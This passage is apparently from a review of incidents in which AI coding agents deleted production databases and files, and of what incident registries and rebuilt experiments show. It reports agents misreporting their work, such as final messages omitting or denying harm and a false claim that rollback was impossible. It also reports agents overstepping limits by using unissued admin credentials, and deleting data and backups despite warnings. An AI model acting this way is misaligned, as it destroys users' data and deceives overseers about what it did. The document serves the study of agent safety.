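However, the model wrote this explanation after the event, with the rules, the command and the result in its context. It could have written the same explanation whatever had led to the deletion. A fresh copy of the model, given the same transcript, could probably write a similar apology for something it had not done. Reasoning that the agent wrote before the request would be better evidence, although that can mislead too.

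Agents' reports are also unreliable about plain facts. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the rollback worked. When Wang and colleagues recreated similar incidents, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

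An agent's fluent explanation of a danger afterwards doesn't show that it recognised the danger beforehand. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 164 harmful sessions by two other models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger, but it never named the danger before acting. The models in *SayDo* named the danger before acting much more often, perhaps because a *Salmonella* culture is a more obvious hazard than a wrong database address.

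The Opus 5 agent's admission was prompt and apparently accurate about the damage, which is some evidence that the agent was honest after the accident, but it shows little about why the accident happened.

### What incident collections leave out

Several groups now collect these reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found 695 cases of agents failing in their dealings with people among the 3,754 records in two public repositories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, including 92 safety failures with no attacker. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective and lists 44 cases in which agents clearly and deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

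None of these collections can show how often agents cause harm, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong. The expected number of reports is

reports = runs × share of runs with harm × share of harmful runs that someone reports

Wang and colleagues count 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents could have become safer, more dangerous or neither over that time, because the count also depends on how much people use them. If people use agents ten times as much and the share of runs that cause harm halves, there will be five times as many reports.

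Reporting also varies between companies. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's technical reports on its own models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 18 from METR's own tests. A company that publishes more about its failures will look worse in such a list. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a software company, warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates. Real harm occurred in 24% of the registry's main group of records, but the share rose to 40% when they removed the ten largest sources.

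Damage that nobody notices is mostly missing from public reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed reports of agents damaging files. In the cases where it was known whether users had noticed the damage, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed. The unnoticed cases are public only because security researchers reported them.

The existing records contain errors. Wang and colleagues compared 253 reports with the most detailed sources they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded, corrected 76, found 2 that the sources contradicted (including the Swedish one), and could not confirm 7. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, lists significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data.

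Logs of complete sessions, including uneventful ones, would be better for estimating how often agents cause damage. Transluce's 8,600 coding sessions are one such source, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another study with 20,574 sessions.

Incident collections are better suited to finding gaps in tests. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that caused harm in ordinary use, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were hijackings through planted instructions. But hijackings of this kind made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which examined 547 safety failures reported by users of coding agents, similarly found that the most serious ones occurred during ordinary tasks. Security researchers look for attacks, so tests based on their work will underrepresent the failures that users report.

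### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the causes named in reports could produce the harm. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, in 108 versions, nearly all with a matched control meant to remove only the suspected cause. In the Replit case, for example, running the project's tests erased the live database, while the same tests in the control used a temporary database.

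Agents based on five current models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs where the suspected cause was present and in at most 1% of runs without it. This difference is much stronger evidence about the cause than a news story or an apology, although the researchers had to guess many details of the original sessions.

They reproduced the harm in 89% of the incidents they rebuilt, but in the main runs the five current models did harm in only 57 of the 108 incidents (53%). The other incidents counted as reproduced needed older or weaker models, or changes to the set-up. Current models may no longer make some of the reported mistakes.

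Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This suggests that the environment matters a great deal, but the incidents varied widely and the models were all recent. Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, compared six small models on nine kinds of database. The rate of permanent data loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% between models and from 0% to 15% between databases, so in this study the model mattered about as much as the database.

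Kaya and colleagues' experiment also included a situation like the one at PocketOS. They planted an administrator's credential in a table, and agents with limited permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, or 0.6%. The rate was low largely because most agents never saw the credential. In the 70 trials in which Qwen3.5-9B saw it, the model used it 20 times, or 29%. Kaya and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the one task designed to test it was uninformative because no agent found the credential.

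Wang and colleagues then tested ways to prevent harm in the rebuilt incidents that each model failed most often. Without any change, the models did harm in 85% to 98% of these runs. Repeating the relevant rule in the user's request lowered the rate to between 67% and 80%. Adding a note about the danger and its consequence after each tool result lowered it to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models.

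Many of these failures were probably mistakes, since the agents acted differently once they had the missing information. But ignorance is a poor explanation for 22 of 49 harmful sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 of 49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the agent kept choosing the harmful step even with a warning immediately before it.

### What tests could have caught and what changed

Existing methods could have exposed three of the five reported failures, but only under conditions that many tests leave out:

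| Report | What the test would have needed |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | A stray token that works and an API that deletes immediately |
| Claude Opus 5 | The real Prisma program, with a copy of the live database within reach |
| Yue's emails | A run long enough to trigger compaction, and a check that the rule survived |
| 48,218 deleted files | Unknown without the session log |
| Swedish television season | None, unless an agent was actually responsible |

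The Opus 5 case shows why the fidelity of a simulated tool can matter. If a language model had imitated Prisma's replies without reflecting that this command wipes the shadow database, the test would have recorded a harmless comparison.

Some companies have changed their interfaces. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and also delays deleting the backups. It plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 has no reset command or shadow database. Madden argues that such accidents are "tool failures" and not really agent failures. That describes the Opus 5 case well, but not cases where an agent takes a token it was never given. Madden's post appeared on the same day as Antipov's article and was the last of a twelve-part series, so Prisma had probably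 planned the change before the July accident.

Asking a person to approve risky actions also prevents harm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a simulated user who approved only what the task required stopped all the harm, but GPT-5.6-luna then completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. A real user might also approve actions less carefully.

Limited permissions protect databases only partly. Kaya and colleagues set up permissions based on database makers' advice, and these generally stopped agents from deleting whole tables, but most still let them delete the rows inside. Backups were more dependable. When the researchers ran 22 scripted mistakes on four kinds of database, the makers' minimum backup set-up restored all the protected data every time.

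Backups protect data from an agent only if the agent cannot delete them. In February 2026 a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club, an online community, deleted the community's live database and its automatic backups. The data was restored a day later because Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept another copy that the agent could not delete.
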